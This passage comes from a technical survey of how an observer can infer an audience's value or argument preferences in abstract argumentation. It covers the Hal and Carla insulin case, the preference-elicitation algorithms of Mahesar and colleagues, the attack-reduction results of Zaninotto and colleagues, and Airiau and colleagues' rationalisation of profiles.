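The opponent then looks for an outside argument y that successfully attacks some member x and that no member successfully attacks. The proponent has four possible answers, to be tried in this order:

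1. **Add a secure defender.** Add an optional argument that attacks y and either has the same value as y or has a value already ranked higher. Its attack will succeed however the remaining values are ranked. It must not conflict with the position.
2. **Rank a value higher.** Rank x's value above y's, so that y's attack fails. This is impossible if they have the same value or if y's value already ranks higher.
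3. **Add a defender and rank its value higher.** Add an optional argument that attacks y but whose value has not been compared with y's, and rank its value above y's. Again, it must not conflict with the position.
4. **Add a defender and further rankings.** Add an optional argument that attacks y but conflicts with the position, and rank values so that the attacks between it and the existing members fail. If necessary, rank its value above y's as well.

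The order is meant to keep as many options open as possible. A new member may have attackers of its own, which the proponent must then answer. A new preference applies to the whole debate and limits the preferences available later. Bench-Capon and colleagues consider a preference the greater commitment, so a defender that needs no new preference comes first. Ranking a value higher comes next because it adds a preference but no new member, while the last two answers add both.

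Their abstract example shows why it helps to keep options open. An argument j attacks a member of the position, and the proponent answers by ranking that member's value above j's. The proponent could instead have chosen preferences that let the position defeat j, but later needs j to defeat another objection. Because j has not been defeated, the proponent can add it to the position and adopt preferences that stop other members from defeating it.

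Trying the answers in this order can still fail at first, because an early choice may leave a later objection without an answer. The proponent then has to go back and choose differently. The translation from 3-SAT shows that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. If Φ is the only desired argument and all the others are optional, a position exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

### Preferences the audience need not hold

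A preference recorded in the dialogue may be sufficient to defend an argument but not necessary. Modgil and Bench-Capon object in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* that the dialogue can require a preference even for an argument that every audience accepts. Their example has the same structure as Bench-Capon's earlier one with colours, in which a is red, b and c are blue, a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a.

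Suppose a is desired and the other arguments are optional. The opponent objects with c. The proponent cannot simply add b to defeat c, because a attacks b, so the proponent next ranks red above blue, which makes c's attack fail. But an audience that ranks blue above red also accepts a, because b then defends it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the recorded preference as evidence about the audience.

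Modgil and Bench-Capon propose a game in which players can put forward and withdraw preferences as arguments. The proponent defends a by asserting red ≻ blue, and the opponent's only reply is blue ≻ red. This reply makes a's attack on b fail, so the proponent can withdraw red ≻ blue, add b, and win without holding any preference. If the proponent is instead defending c, which an audience accepts only if it ranks red above blue, the game ends with the proponent committed to red ≻ blue. Modgil and Bench-Capon also question whether a player should always try a defending argument before asserting a preference. When the proponent defends a, asserting the preference first is useful because it forces the opponent to commit to the opposite one.

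### Hal and Carla's positions

The insulin case has twelve arguments, including four already introduced. A1 says that Hal should take the insulin (LH), A3 that he should compensate Carla (LC), A10 that he should not take it because of her wealth (WC), and A11 that he should not compensate her because of his own (WH). The others are:

- A2: Hal should not take the insulin, for the sake of Carla's life (LC).
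- A4: Carla has money (truth).
- A5: Carla should buy more insulin, for the sake of Hal's wealth (WH).
- A6: Carla has no money (truth).
- A7: Carla should not buy more insulin, for the sake of her wealth (WC).
- A8: Hal has money (truth).
- A9: Hal has no money (truth).
- A12: Carla should buy more insulin, for the sake of her life (LC).

Suppose Hal and Carla both have money. Bench-Capon and colleagues look for a position that both could accept. The desired arguments are A1, which Hal wants, A3, which Carla wants, and the facts A4 and A8, which must be included. The rejected arguments are A2 and A10, which Hal wants to exclude.

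The opponent objects to A1 with A10 and then to A3 with A11. Neither objection has an attacker, so the proponent can answer only by ranking Hal's life above Carla's wealth (LH ≻ WC) and Carla's life above Hal's wealth (LC ≻ WH). A2 also attacks A1, but needs no answer because A4 defeats it.

These two preferences allow the same six orderings as the first row of the earlier table. They exclude a selfish Hal, who ranks his wealth above Carla's life, and a self-sacrificing Hal, who ranks her wealth above his own life.

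Now suppose Hal wants to keep his money. He drops A3 and adds A5 and A11 to his desired arguments. A7 attacks A5, so the proponent ranks WH above WC, and A10 again requires LH ≻ WC. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that Hal must be either selfish or self-interested. A self-interested Hal has the ordering LH ≻ LC ≻ WH ≻ WC.

That conclusion may be too generous. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon list A3 as an objection to A5, because compensation from Hal is an alternative to Carla paying for more insulin. If we include that attack, a self-interested Hal cannot hold this position. He ranks LC above WH, so A11's attack on A3 fails and A3 defeats A5. The dialogue does not show this because it leaves LC and WH unranked, which lets A11's attack succeed.

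This is the same weakness as in step 5a of FIND AUDIENCE, and here too there may be no complete ordering that works. Suppose x and z attack each other, as do y and w. Let x and w have value a, and let y and z have value b. An audience that has not ranked a and b can hold {x, y}, because each member defeats its own attacker. An audience with a complete ordering cannot hold both, because keeping x requires a ≻ b and keeping y requires b ≻ a. (This example is not from the literature.) An observer who assumes that the audience ranks every value should therefore check whether a complete ordering supports the position.

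### Coleman's and Christie's positions

The legal theorists who discussed the case differ most clearly when Hal has no money. Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Bench-Capon and colleagues interpret this to mean that he should not take it if he cannot pay. Christie thought Hal's need would justify taking it even then, because nobody should die of poverty, and concluded that Hal could not be obliged to compensate Carla even when he was able to.

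The dialogue gives the following positions for the two theorists:

| | Coleman | Christie |
|---|---|---|
| Desired arguments | A2, A9 | A1, A9 |
| Rejected argument | A1 | A2 |
| Optional arguments added | A6 | A4, A12 |
| Preference recorded | LC ≻ WH | LH ≻ WC |
| Assumption about Carla | She has no money | She has money |

For Coleman, the opponent first objects to A2 with A5, that Carla could buy more insulin. The proponent answers by ranking Carla's life above Hal's wealth. The opponent then objects with A4, that Carla has money, and the proponent adds A6, that she has none.

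For Christie, the opponent first objects to A1 with A10, and the proponent ranks Hal's life above Carla's wealth. The opponent next objects with A2, that Carla may die. The proponent adds A12, that Carla should buy more insulin to protect her life. The opponent replies with A6, that she cannot afford it, and the proponent adds A4, that she can.

Coleman's recorded preference for LC over WH seems unnecessary. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's account, A6 also attacks A5, since Carla cannot buy insulin without money. The proponent could therefore have followed the rule of trying a secure defender first, adding A6 at the start to answer both objections without that preference.

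The dialogue also treats A4 and A6, the assumptions about Carla's money, as optional, so each theorist's proponent can add whichever one helps. But an audience cannot choose whether Carla has money. If Carla has none, Christie's position loses A4, which defeated A2, and A12, which depends on Carla having money. The proponent would then have to rank Hal's life above both Carla's life and her wealth. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also find that when neither person has money, only audiences with LH ≻ LC accept A1. An observer who knows the facts should fix them before starting the dialogue. Otherwise, the proponent may assume a convenient fact where the audience would need a preference.

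### Rejected arguments that the audience still accepts

Putting an argument in the rejected group keeps it out of the position but does not ensure that the audience rejects it. In Hal and Carla's joint position, for example, A10 is in the rejected group, but every audience accepts it.

In Coleman's case the omission affects the main conclusion. The ordering LH ≻ LC ≻ WH ≻ WC satisfies the recorded preference, LC ≻ WH. But A2's and A10's attacks on A1 both fail under this ordering, so the audience accepts A1 as well as A2. That audience would have Hal take the insulin although neither he nor Carla can pay for more, which Coleman's position was supposed to rule out.

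This may not matter to a debater who only wants to avoid relying on an argument. An observer who knows that the audience rejects an argument must also require that some accepted argument attacks it and has a value that ranks at least as high. Set Acceptance applies this constraint to every excluded argument. For Coleman to reject A1, either Carla's life or her wealth must rank above Hal's life. If Carla's life also ranks above her wealth, then in either case it must rank above Hal's life, a preference that the dialogue does not require.

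## Recovering preferences between individual arguments

All the methods so far need someone to label each argument with the value it promotes. If the labels are missing or disputed, an observer can still ask which preferences between the arguments themselves would explain the accepted set. In preference-based argumentation, which Amgoud and Cayrol introduced in 1998, an audience ranks arguments instead of values and may rank two of them equally. In the basic version, an attack fails when the audience prefers the attacked argument to its attacker, just as with values. The notation x ≽ y means that x ranks at least as high as y.

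### What is lost without values

A preference between values applies to every pair of arguments with those values, so a value ordering inferred from a debate about income tax can predict verdicts in a debate about inheritance tax. If the preference is between two arguments instead, it applies only to that pair, except for what follows when it is combined with other preferences.

Ranking arguments is the same as giving each argument its own value, so the two kinds of constraint from Set Acceptance also apply here. Attacks between accepted arguments must fail, and every excluded argument must have an accepted attacker that ranks at least as high.

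These constraints are much easier to meet than they were with shared values, because the audience can rank every accepted argument above every excluded one. If the audience ranks arguments without ties and no argument attacks itself, suitable preferences exist exactly when every excluded argument has an accepted attacker and the attacks between accepted arguments contain no cycle. If the observer knows only some of the accepted arguments, it is enough that the attacks between those arguments contain no cycle, since the audience can rank them above everything else. With shared values, the problem with partial knowledge is NP-complete.

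The problem is easier because preferences between arguments can explain almost any set of verdicts. In the insulin case, no ordering of life and wealth explains an audience that would let Hal take the insulin and keep his money, but the preferences A1 ≻ A10 and A11 ≽ A3 do. However, these preferences would fit the recorded verdicts equally well if the audience wanted Hal to pay and someone had written down the wrong verdict on A3.

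### Three cases

Because one solution is easy to find, the first researchers to work on this problem tried to list them all. Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2018) gave an algorithm for this in *Computing Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* and extended it in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024). The input is a set of arguments, the attacks between them, and an accepted set. Each solution is a set of preferences that should make the given set the only possible accepted set.

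No argument in the accepted set may attack another. This rules out {A1, A10, A11} in the insulin case, because A10 attacks A1. It also rules out the most informative kind of observation, in which an audience accepts an argument even though it also accepts an objection to it.

The algorithm compares accepted arguments with the excluded arguments that attack them or that they attack. Let α be accepted and β excluded:

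- **Case 1.** β attacks α, and no other accepted argument attacks β. Then α ≻ β.
- **Case 2.** α attacks β, and β does not attack α. Then α ≻ β or the two tie.
- **Case 3.** β attacks α, and another accepted argument γ attacks β. Then α ≻ β, β ≻ α or the two tie, because γ defends α anyway.

Their running example has five arguments. A attacks B, C attacks B, C and D attack each other, and D attacks E. For the accepted set {A, C, E}, the cases give:

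| Comparison | Case | Options |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 1 | C ≻ D |
| A and B | 2 | A ≻ B, or a tie |
| C and B | 2 | C ≻ B, or a tie |
| E and D | 3 | E ≻ D, D ≻ E, or a tie |

Multiplying the options gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 solutions. The other accepted set they consider, {A, D}, has four solutions. It requires D ≻ C and allows A to rank above or tie with B, and D to rank above or tie with E.

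Every case 2 comparison doubles the number of solutions, and every case 3 comparison triples it. With p case 2 comparisons and q case 3 comparisons, the algorithm lists 2^p × 3^q solutions. Ten of each would give about 60 million.

Mahesar and colleagues also compare the preference lists for two accepted sets to find preferences that appear in only one. C ≻ D appears only for {A, C, E} and D ≻ C only for {A, D}, and the two audiences must differ on this pair. C ≻ B also appears only for {A, C, E}, but an audience that accepts {A, D} could hold that preference too. The second list omits it only because that audience rejects both C and B, and the algorithm never compares two excluded arguments.

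In *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2020), Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos adapted the method to a theory that builds arguments from assumptions. In this version, the preferences are between assumptions. Because several arguments can rest on the same assumption, this restores some of the consistency that shared values provide.

### Solutions the cases miss

Case 2 is too strict when an excluded argument has more than one accepted attacker. Suppose an audience accepts α and γ, which both attack the excluded argument β. One successful attack defeats β, so an audience with γ ≻ β ≻ α accepts exactly α and γ. But case 2 requires both α and γ to rank at least as high as β, so the algorithm omits this solution. For example, someone may reject a tax because of a strong objection about enterprise while accepting a weak objection about paperwork. The algorithm would wrongly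 output that this person ranks the paperwork objection at least as high as the argument for the tax.

In the five-argument example, A and C both attack B. The audience must not rank B above both of them, but it may rank B above one. That leaves eight of the nine ways to compare B with A and C, whereas case 2 allows four. Multiplying by the three options for E and D gives 24 solutions, twice as many as the algorithm lists. (This count and the examples in the rest of this subsection are not from the literature.)

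The 2018 abstract claims to cover "all possible sets of preferences", but in the 2024 article, the search is described as restricted to the three cases. The article's completeness proof shows that the algorithm finds every solution those cases allow, but not that the cases cover every solution.

The algorithm printed in 2024 is stricter still. Its case 3 applies only when the defender γ has no attackers, and otherwise the comparison falls under case 1. In the example, C defends E against D, but D attacks C. The printed algorithm therefore requires E ≻ D and would list four solutions, whereas the article's worked example has twelve. A companion paper by Mahesar, *Computing Argument Preferences and Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, counts any accepted defender.

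The looser condition, under which any accepted defender counts, can produce wrong solutions. Suppose α attacks β₂, β₂ attacks γ, γ attacks β₁, and β₁ attacks α. The accepted set is {α, γ}, whose members defend each other. Under the looser condition, the algorithm allows all four arguments to tie. Every attack then succeeds, and {β₁, β₂} is just as good an accepted set as {α, γ}. The stricter condition avoids this problem but misses more of the right solutions.

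Neither version checks that the preferences in a solution are consistent. Suppose γ has no attackers and attacks both β₁ and β₂, each of which attacks both α₁ and α₂. The accepted set is {α₁, α₂, γ}. Two comparisons fall under case 2 and four under case 3, so the algorithm lists 2² × 3⁴ = 324 solutions. One of them contains α₁ ≻ β₁, β₁ ≻ α₂, α₂ ≻ β₂ and β₂ ≻ α₁, which form a cycle. An audience could consistently hold the preferences in only 110 of the 324 solutions.

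### How large a debate the algorithm can handle

Mahesar and colleagues tested the exact algorithm on random debates, in which each possible attack was present with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They used three definitions of an accepted set, all from Dung. Besides preferred extensions, they used the grounded extension, which one builds by repeatedly accepting arguments that have no remaining attackers and discarding what those arguments attack. They also used stable extensions, which contain no internal attacks and attack every argument outside them. For each combination of settings, they averaged the results of ten debates. The table shows some of the largest:

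| Accepted set | Attack probability | Arguments | Average number of solutions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0.25 | 12 | 160,976 | 103 seconds |
| Grounded | 0.5 | 11 | 352,546 | 28 minutes |
| Grounded | 0.75 | 11 | 559,968 | 12 minutes |
| Preferred | 0.25 | 16 | 20,480 | 25 seconds |
| Preferred | 0.75 | 16 | 48 | 3 milliseconds |
| Stable | 0.25 | 15 | 73,677 | 48 seconds |
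| Stable | 0.75 | 16 | 346 | 15 milliseconds |

They consider the exact algorithm impractical beyond 12 arguments for grounded extensions and 16 for the other two. The twelve-argument insulin case is about as large as it can handle. But ten debates per setting is a small sample, and the averages vary erratically. For grounded extensions with attack probability 0.5, the average falls from 352,546 solutions with 11 arguments to 2,190 with 12.

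More attacks generally meant more solutions for grounded extensions but fewer for preferred and stable ones. This is probably because a defender must have no attackers. A grounded extension is empty unless some argument has no attackers, and Mahesar and colleagues discarded debates with empty grounded extensions. Every debate left in the grounded tests therefore had an argument that could serve as a defender, and each argument it defended added case 3 comparisons. In the preferred and stable tests, a dense debate often has no such argument, so most comparisons fall under case 1 and have only one option.

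For larger debates, they propose what they call an approximate algorithm. It applies case 1 as before but picks one option at random for each comparison under case 2 or 3, so it gives a single solution instead of a list. With up to 60 arguments, it took at most 4 milliseconds on average. The name is a little misleading, since the solution is one of those on the exact algorithm's list. An observer who sees only that solution cannot tell which of its preferences the audience must hold and which were chosen at random.

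A separate algorithm verifies the solutions. It applies the preferences by either deleting or reversing attacks on preferred arguments. It then computes all accepted sets and checks that there is only one and that it matches the input. Every solution passed with both methods. This confirms that the listed preferences produce the right accepted sets in those debates, but the check cannot detect missing solutions. It would also miss circular preferences, because it processes each attack separately.

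Mahesar and colleagues conclude that checking by deletion is faster for grounded and preferred extensions, and that checking by reversal is faster for stable ones. The result for stable extensions depends mostly on one average, for 16 arguments and an attack probability of 0.25, where deletion took 20 seconds and reversal 6. With 15 arguments, deletion took 5 seconds and reversal 11.

### Four rules for what a preference does to an attack

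Deletion and reversal are both reductions, which are rules for turning attacks and preferences into a set of successful attacks. Reversal arose because deletion lets an audience accept two arguments even though one attacks the other. That is reasonable when the arguments are about what to do, since both can be sound. But if one argument concludes that Hal has money and the other that he has none, no preference should let an audience accept both.

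Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, study four reductions. All four leave an attack alone if the attacker ranks at least as high as its target. They differ only when a attacks b, b does not attack a, and the audience prefers b:

| Reduction | Result when a attacks b and b ≻ a |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Neither attacks the other |
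| Reversal | b attacks a |
| Weak deletion | a still attacks b |
| Combined | Each attacks the other |

If a and b attack each other, every reduction keeps only the attack by the preferred argument. If only the less preferred argument attacks, weak deletion keeps that attack, while the combined reduction keeps it and adds an attack in the opposite direction.

In *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, Kaci, van der Torre and Villata (2018) compared reductions of this kind and introduced a new one. They used six principles to classify twenty ways of bringing preferences into argumentation. One advantage they report is that adding preferences under the new reduction also enlarges the sets of accepted arguments. This may be a good reason for a designer to choose the reduction, but it is not evidence that people reason that way.

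### What a single attack reveals

The choice of reduction can completely change what an observer infers. Suppose a debate consists of one attack, by a on b. The table shows which preferences explain each set of verdicts, where "undecided" means that the audience neither accepts nor rejects an argument:

| Verdicts | Deletion | Reversal | Weak deletion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only a, rejects b | a ≽ b | a ≽ b | any | any |
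| Accepts only b, rejects a | none | b ≻ a | none | b ≻ a |
| Accepts both | b ≻ a | none | none | none |
| Undecided on both | none | none | none | b ≻ a |

An audience with no preferences would accept only a, and all four reductions can explain this outcome. Under deletion and reversal, it shows that the audience does not prefer b to a. Under weak deletion and the combined reduction, it is consistent with any preference between the two. Weak deletion keeps a's attack on b whatever the audience prefers. Under the combined reduction, b ≻ a makes the two arguments attack each other, so the audience can still accept a and reject b.

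Under the combined reduction, b ≻ a allows three outcomes: the audience accepts only a, accepts only b, or remains undecided on both. In the table, a preference counts as an explanation if it allows the observed verdicts. If the observer instead requires a preference to rule out every other outcome, as Mahesar and colleagues do, accepting only a does show that a ≽ b under the combined reduction. But the combined reduction no longer explains an audience that accepts only b.

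### When preferences can explain a set of verdicts

Zaninotto and colleagues generalise this table to debates of any size. Their input is a labelling, which marks each argument as in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. A labelling is complete if each argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. They ask whether some preferences make the given labelling complete after the reduction.

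A labelling contains more information than an accepted set because it separates rejected arguments from undecided ones. This can make an inverse problem much easier. Zaninotto and colleagues cite a result by Mumford and others that recovering successful attacks takes polynomial time from complete labellings but is NP-complete from accepted sets alone.

For **reversal**, suitable preferences exist exactly when three conditions hold:

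1. No attack connects two accepted arguments, or an accepted argument and an undecided one.
2. Every rejected argument attacks an accepted argument or has an accepted attacker.
3. Every connected group of undecided arguments contains a cycle of attacks.

The first condition is necessary because reversal can change the direction of an attack but cannot remove it, so an attack between two accepted arguments would always leave one of them with an accepted attacker. The second is enough because the audience can rank accepted arguments above rejected ones, which makes every attack between them run from the accepted argument to the rejected one.

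The third condition is needed because every undecided argument must have an undecided attacker, which in a finite group requires a cycle. Preferences cannot create that cycle. After reversal, every attack goes from an argument to one that ranks no higher, so all the arguments in a cycle must tie. Ties do not reverse attacks, so the cycle existed before the reversal. If the group contains a cycle, the audience can rank its members equally at the top and rank the other arguments lower the further they are from it. Every argument outside the cycle then has an attacker one step closer to the cycle.

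The **combined** reduction has the same first two conditions but a weaker third one, which requires only that every undecided argument attack or be attacked by some undecided argument. A cycle isn't needed beforehand because this reduction can turn a single attack into a pair of mutual attacks, as in the last row of the one-attack table.

Under **weak deletion**, preferences that explain a labelling exist only if the labelling was complete before the reduction. A preference can only remove one of two mutual attacks, and a complete labelling stays complete when that attack is restored. An audience that ranks all the arguments equally therefore explains every labelling that weak deletion can explain. A labelling may rule out some preferences, but it cannot show that the audience strictly prefers one argument to another.

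### The ranking algorithm for deletion

For deletion, Zaninotto and colleagues give an algorithm instead of a list of conditions. It first checks that every rejected argument has an accepted attacker, since deletion cannot create attacks. The rejected arguments can then go at the bottom of the ranking and need no further checks.

The algorithm gives each remaining argument a number, with lower numbers for more preferred arguments. The numbers must meet two requirements. First, if one argument attacks another and at least one of them is accepted, the attack must fail, so the attacker needs the higher number. Second, every undecided argument needs an undecided attacker whose number is no higher than its own, so that at least one attack keeps it undecided. The algorithm works as follows:

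1. Give every argument the number 0.
2. Go through the accepted arguments and raise each one's number, if necessary, until it is higher than the number of every argument it attacks.
3. Go through the undecided arguments. Report failure if one has no undecided attacker. Otherwise raise its number, if necessary, until it is at least as high as the lowest number among its undecided attackers and higher than the number of every accepted argument it attacks.
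4. Report failure if any number exceeds the number of arguments.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing changes, then return the numbers.

(The published version goes through both kinds of argument in a single list, which does not affect the answer.)

Suppose p is accepted, and q and r are undecided. Let q attack p, let p attack r, and let q and r attack each other. In the first round, p's number must be higher than r's, so p gets 1. Then q's number must be higher than p's, so q gets 2. The only undecided attacker of r is q, so r's number must be at least as high as q's, and r also gets 2. Then p must rise to 3 and q to 4. Since 4 exceeds the number of arguments, the algorithm reports failure.

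If r also attacks itself, r has an undecided attacker whose number always equals its own, so it can stay at 0. The algorithm stops with r at 0, p at 1 and q at 2, which means r ≻ p ≻ q. No attack on p succeeds, so p is accepted. The attack by r on itself leaves r undecided, and r's attack on q leaves q undecided as well. (This example is not from the paper.)

The algorithm never raises a number further than it has to. If a solution exists, there is one in which every number is less than the number of arguments, and the algorithm's numbers never exceed the ones in that solution. So if a number exceeds the limit, there is no solution. With n arguments, each number can rise only about n times, so there are at most about n² rounds. Each round takes time proportional to n if the program stores the highest and lowest numbers it needs instead of searching for them, so the total running time is O(n³).

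The cubic bound is for finding one solution, so it doesn't conflict with the exponential running time of the algorithm of Mahesar and colleagues, since writing out an exponential number of solutions takes that long. Zaninotto and colleagues say that the earlier method is incomplete, but they don't give an example. The 2024 article defines its preferences by deletion and uses reversal only as a second way to check the results, so they are wrong to describe it as using a reduction in which preferences reverse attacks.

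When several solutions exist, Zaninotto and colleagues suggest looking for the one with the fewest strict preferences, or one that agrees with what the observer already knows. They leave noisy verdicts for later work, but propose handling them by allowing a limited number of mismatches between the observed labelling and a complete one.

### Finding out which rule an audience uses

The existence results also show how far the four reductions overlap. If deletion can explain a labelling and so can reversal or the combined reduction, the labelling was already complete without any preferences. So when an audience departs from what Dung's theory would predict without preferences, deletion cannot explain the departure if either of the other two can. The combined reduction can explain every labelling that reversal can.

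To show that the reductions differ, Zaninotto and colleagues use a debate in which the only attack is by a on b. They say that only deletion explains one of their three labellings, in which a is undecided and b is accepted. This appears to be a mistake, because nothing attacks a and deletion cannot add an attack, so a must be accepted. Their algorithm would also report failure, because a has no undecided attacker. Their conclusion still holds, because only deletion explains the labelling in which both arguments are accepted.

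An observer could therefore learn something about an audience's reduction from its verdicts. For instance, someone who accepts both an argument and an objection to it is not using reversal. But this works only if the verdicts are accurate and the audience uses the same reduction throughout. When the labelling is already complete without preferences, every reduction can explain it, so the observer has to assume one. Similarly, someone inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour has to assume how the agent makes decisions. Zaninotto and colleagues propose studying people to find out when each reduction applies.

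## Explaining several people's views with one set of arguments and values

The methods so far explain one audience's views at a time and take the attacks as given. But people discussing a question may disagree about which objections have any force, and an observer may have no independent record of the attacks or the values behind the arguments. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017) asked when differences in how people rank values could explain such disagreements, in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*.

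In their model, each person reports the arguments they know of and the attacks between those arguments that they regard as successful. A collection of these reports is called a profile. To rationalise a profile is to find

- one set of attacks, the same for everyone (the common attacks);
- one value label for each argument, also the same for everyone;
- a value ordering for each person, which may be partial or contain ties.

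The shared arguments, values and attacks, together with each person's value ordering, must reproduce every report exactly. Each person keeps the common attacks that succeed under their ordering and drops the rest. Preferences can only remove attacks, so every attack that anyone reports must be a common attack.

### What reports about attacks reveal

Whether someone accepts an attack reveals more about their value ordering than whether they accept an argument. Someone who says that x's attack on y fails must rank η(y) above η(x), and someone who says it succeeds must not rank them that way. The observer can infer this without working out which other arguments the person accepts, or which of several attackers defeated an argument. In Bench-Capon's example with colours, learning that someone accepts the red argument a doesn't help, because every audience accepts it. But someone who says that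 the blue argument c's attack on a fails must rank red above blue.

The drawback is that people more often say which arguments they accept. Airiau and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example in which three people accept {A}, {A, C} and {A, B}. If nobody reports two arguments as attacking each other, the first person could have made three different reports about attacks, and the other two could each have made five. That gives 75 possible profiles. Many of them are impossible to rationalise, so comparing people narrows down what each of them might have reported. Checking all 75 by hand leaves 25, even with free choice of labels. (This count is not from the paper.)

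### Two people and three arguments

Airiau and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people who know the same arguments, A, B and C. The first person reports that A attacks B, B attacks C, and A attacks C. The second reports only that A attacks B and B attacks C.

We can rationalise this profile by taking the first person's three attacks as the common attacks and giving each argument its own value. The first person then needs no preferences. The second must rank C's value above A's but can leave B's value unranked. Only A's attack on C fails under that ordering, as required.

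No complete ranking of the values would work for the second person. C's value must rank above A's, but keeping the other two attacks would require A's to rank at least as high as B's, and B's at least as high as C's. A, B and C also need three different values. If B shared A's value, B's attack on C would fail too, and if B shared C's value, A's attack on B would fail.

Suppose instead that the first person reports that A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A, while the second reports no attacks. The second person must then rank B's value above A's, C's above B's, and A's above C's. These rankings form a cycle whichever values the arguments have, so nothing can rationalise the profile.

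### Testing a profile

An observer who doesn't know the common attacks can always explain a single person's report by assuming that the common attacks are exactly the reported ones and that the person has no preferences. The problem becomes interesting only when the observer knows the attacks, or when a second person reports an attack that the first one drops.

Suppose the observer knows the attacks but not the labels. Giving every argument its own value leaves the most freedom, since shared values only add constraints. Airiau and colleagues prove that some ordering, possibly partial, then explains a person's report exactly when three conditions hold:

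1. Every reported attack is one of the known attacks.
2. The dropped attacks contain no cycle.
3. If the person keeps x's attack on y, no chain of dropped attacks leads from x to y.

The third condition is necessary because an attack is dropped only when the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's. A chain of dropped attacks from x to y would therefore put η(y) above η(x), and x's attack on y would fail.

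If the observer also knows the labels, the test is similar but applies to values. The dropped attacks must not produce a cycle of preferences between values, so nobody can drop an attack between two arguments with the same value. In the third condition, the chain can now jump from one argument to any other with the same value. Both tests take polynomial time.

When there are several people and the attacks are unknown, the observer can treat an attack as common if and only if at least one person reports it. Leaving out a reported attack would make somebody's report impossible to explain, and adding an unreported one would only mean that everyone who knows both arguments must have dropped it. The observer can then test each person separately, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time whether the observer knows the attacks, the labels, both or neither.

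### Limiting the number of values

People usually argue from a few values, so an observer may want an explanation that uses at most k. For one person with a complete ordering that may contain ties, Airiau and colleagues turn this into the problem of giving each argument a whole number from 1 to k, with higher numbers for more important values. The number for x must be at least as high as the number for y if the person keeps x's attack on y, and lower if the person drops it.

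They use a general result about integer programs to show that this takes polynomial time. A simpler method, similar to the ranking algorithm of Zaninotto and colleagues, is to give every argument the number 1 and raise a number whenever one of these requirements fails. If a number exceeds k, there is no solution. Otherwise, the highest number at the end is the minimum number of values needed.

With several people and a limited number of values, the observer cannot test each person separately, because everyone must share the same labels. Airiau and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for any limit of three or more, using graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. Each point becomes an argument, and each link becomes an attack in one direction or the other. For every pair of arguments, one person knows only those two and reports no attack between them.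 Linked arguments must then have different values, so labelling the arguments with k values is the same as colouring the graph with k colours.

The table shows how the complexity depends on the limit, assuming that the labels are unknown:

| Limit on the number of values | One person | Several people |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Two, and everyone knows the same arguments | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
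| k values, complete orderings | Polynomial time | NP-complete for k ≥ 3 |
| k values, partial orderings allowed | NP-complete for k = 6 | NP-complete for k ≥ 3 |
| A fixed number fewer than the number of arguments | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Airiau and colleagues left open the case of one person with a partial ordering. The following proof of the result for six values is not from the literature. It starts with a graph and adds a separate triangle, which doesn't affect whether three colours are enough. Each point p then becomes two arguments, low(p) and high(p), and the person drops low(p)'s attack on high(p). For every link between p and q, the person keeps low(p)'s attack on high(q) and low(q)'s attack on high(p). The triangle's three pairs of arguments need six different values, and the kept attacks rule out any preference except the one within each pair. Every other point must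 therefore use one of the same three pairs of values, and linked points must use different pairs. Assigning values to the arguments is then equivalent to colouring the graph with three colours.

Requiring complete orderings can also increase the number of values an explanation needs. Airiau and colleagues construct reports that a partial ordering can explain with three values, however many arguments there are, while a complete ordering needs more values as the number of arguments grows. They cite an experiment by Greige in which such differences were extremely rare in randomly generated profiles.

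### How much a successful explanation shows

An explanation is weak evidence about someone's values if the model could have explained almost any report. Suppose the observer knows that A attacks B, B attacks C, and A attacks C. A person can keep or drop each attack, so there are eight possible reports. The number that the model can explain depends on what the observer is free to choose. (These counts are not from the literature.)

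| What the observer can choose | Reports explained, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Only the ordering; A and B share one value, and C has another | 2 |
| The ordering and the labels, with at most two values | 5 |
| A complete ordering and any labels | 6 |
| A partial or complete ordering and any labels | 7 |
| The common attacks as well | 8 |

With known labels, the person must either keep all three attacks or drop both attacks on C. If they drop both, they rank C's value above the one that A and B share. With free labels and partial orderings, the model can fit every report except one that keeps A's attack on C and drops the other two attacks.

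Assigning values to arguments freely also makes the inferred preferences less meaningful. Airiau and colleagues note that an explanation always still works after its values are swapped around. An observer might therefore learn that someone ranks C's value above A's without learning whether C's value is equality or enterprise. If every argument has its own value, the observer learns only that the person prefers C to A.

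An observer who does not know the common attacks can infer value preferences only where people differ. If all the members of a council rank equality above enterprise, none of them will report that an enterprise-based objection to an equality-based argument succeeds. The observer will conclude that there was no such attack, and will infer no preference.

Knowing the attacks and labels may not be enough to determine the ordering. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, considered people who rank all the values without ties. They showed that reports are guaranteed to identify everyone's ordering only if, for every pair of values, some attack connects an argument with one value to an argument with the other. A particular person's ordering can be identified if attacks connect each pair of values that are adjacent in it. If no attack connects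 two adjacent values, swapping them leaves the report unchanged.

Lisowski and colleagues give an example in which such a swap matters. Three experts consider banning diesel cars, an argument based on environmental responsibility. One objection is that artisans can't afford new cars (social fairness), and another is that electric cars need too many new charging stations (infrastructure). Economic viability is the fourth value. No attack connects fairness with infrastructure, so the second expert's report fits two orderings:

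- economy ≻ environment ≻ fairness ≻ infrastructure;
- economy ≻ environment ≻ infrastructure ≻ fairness.

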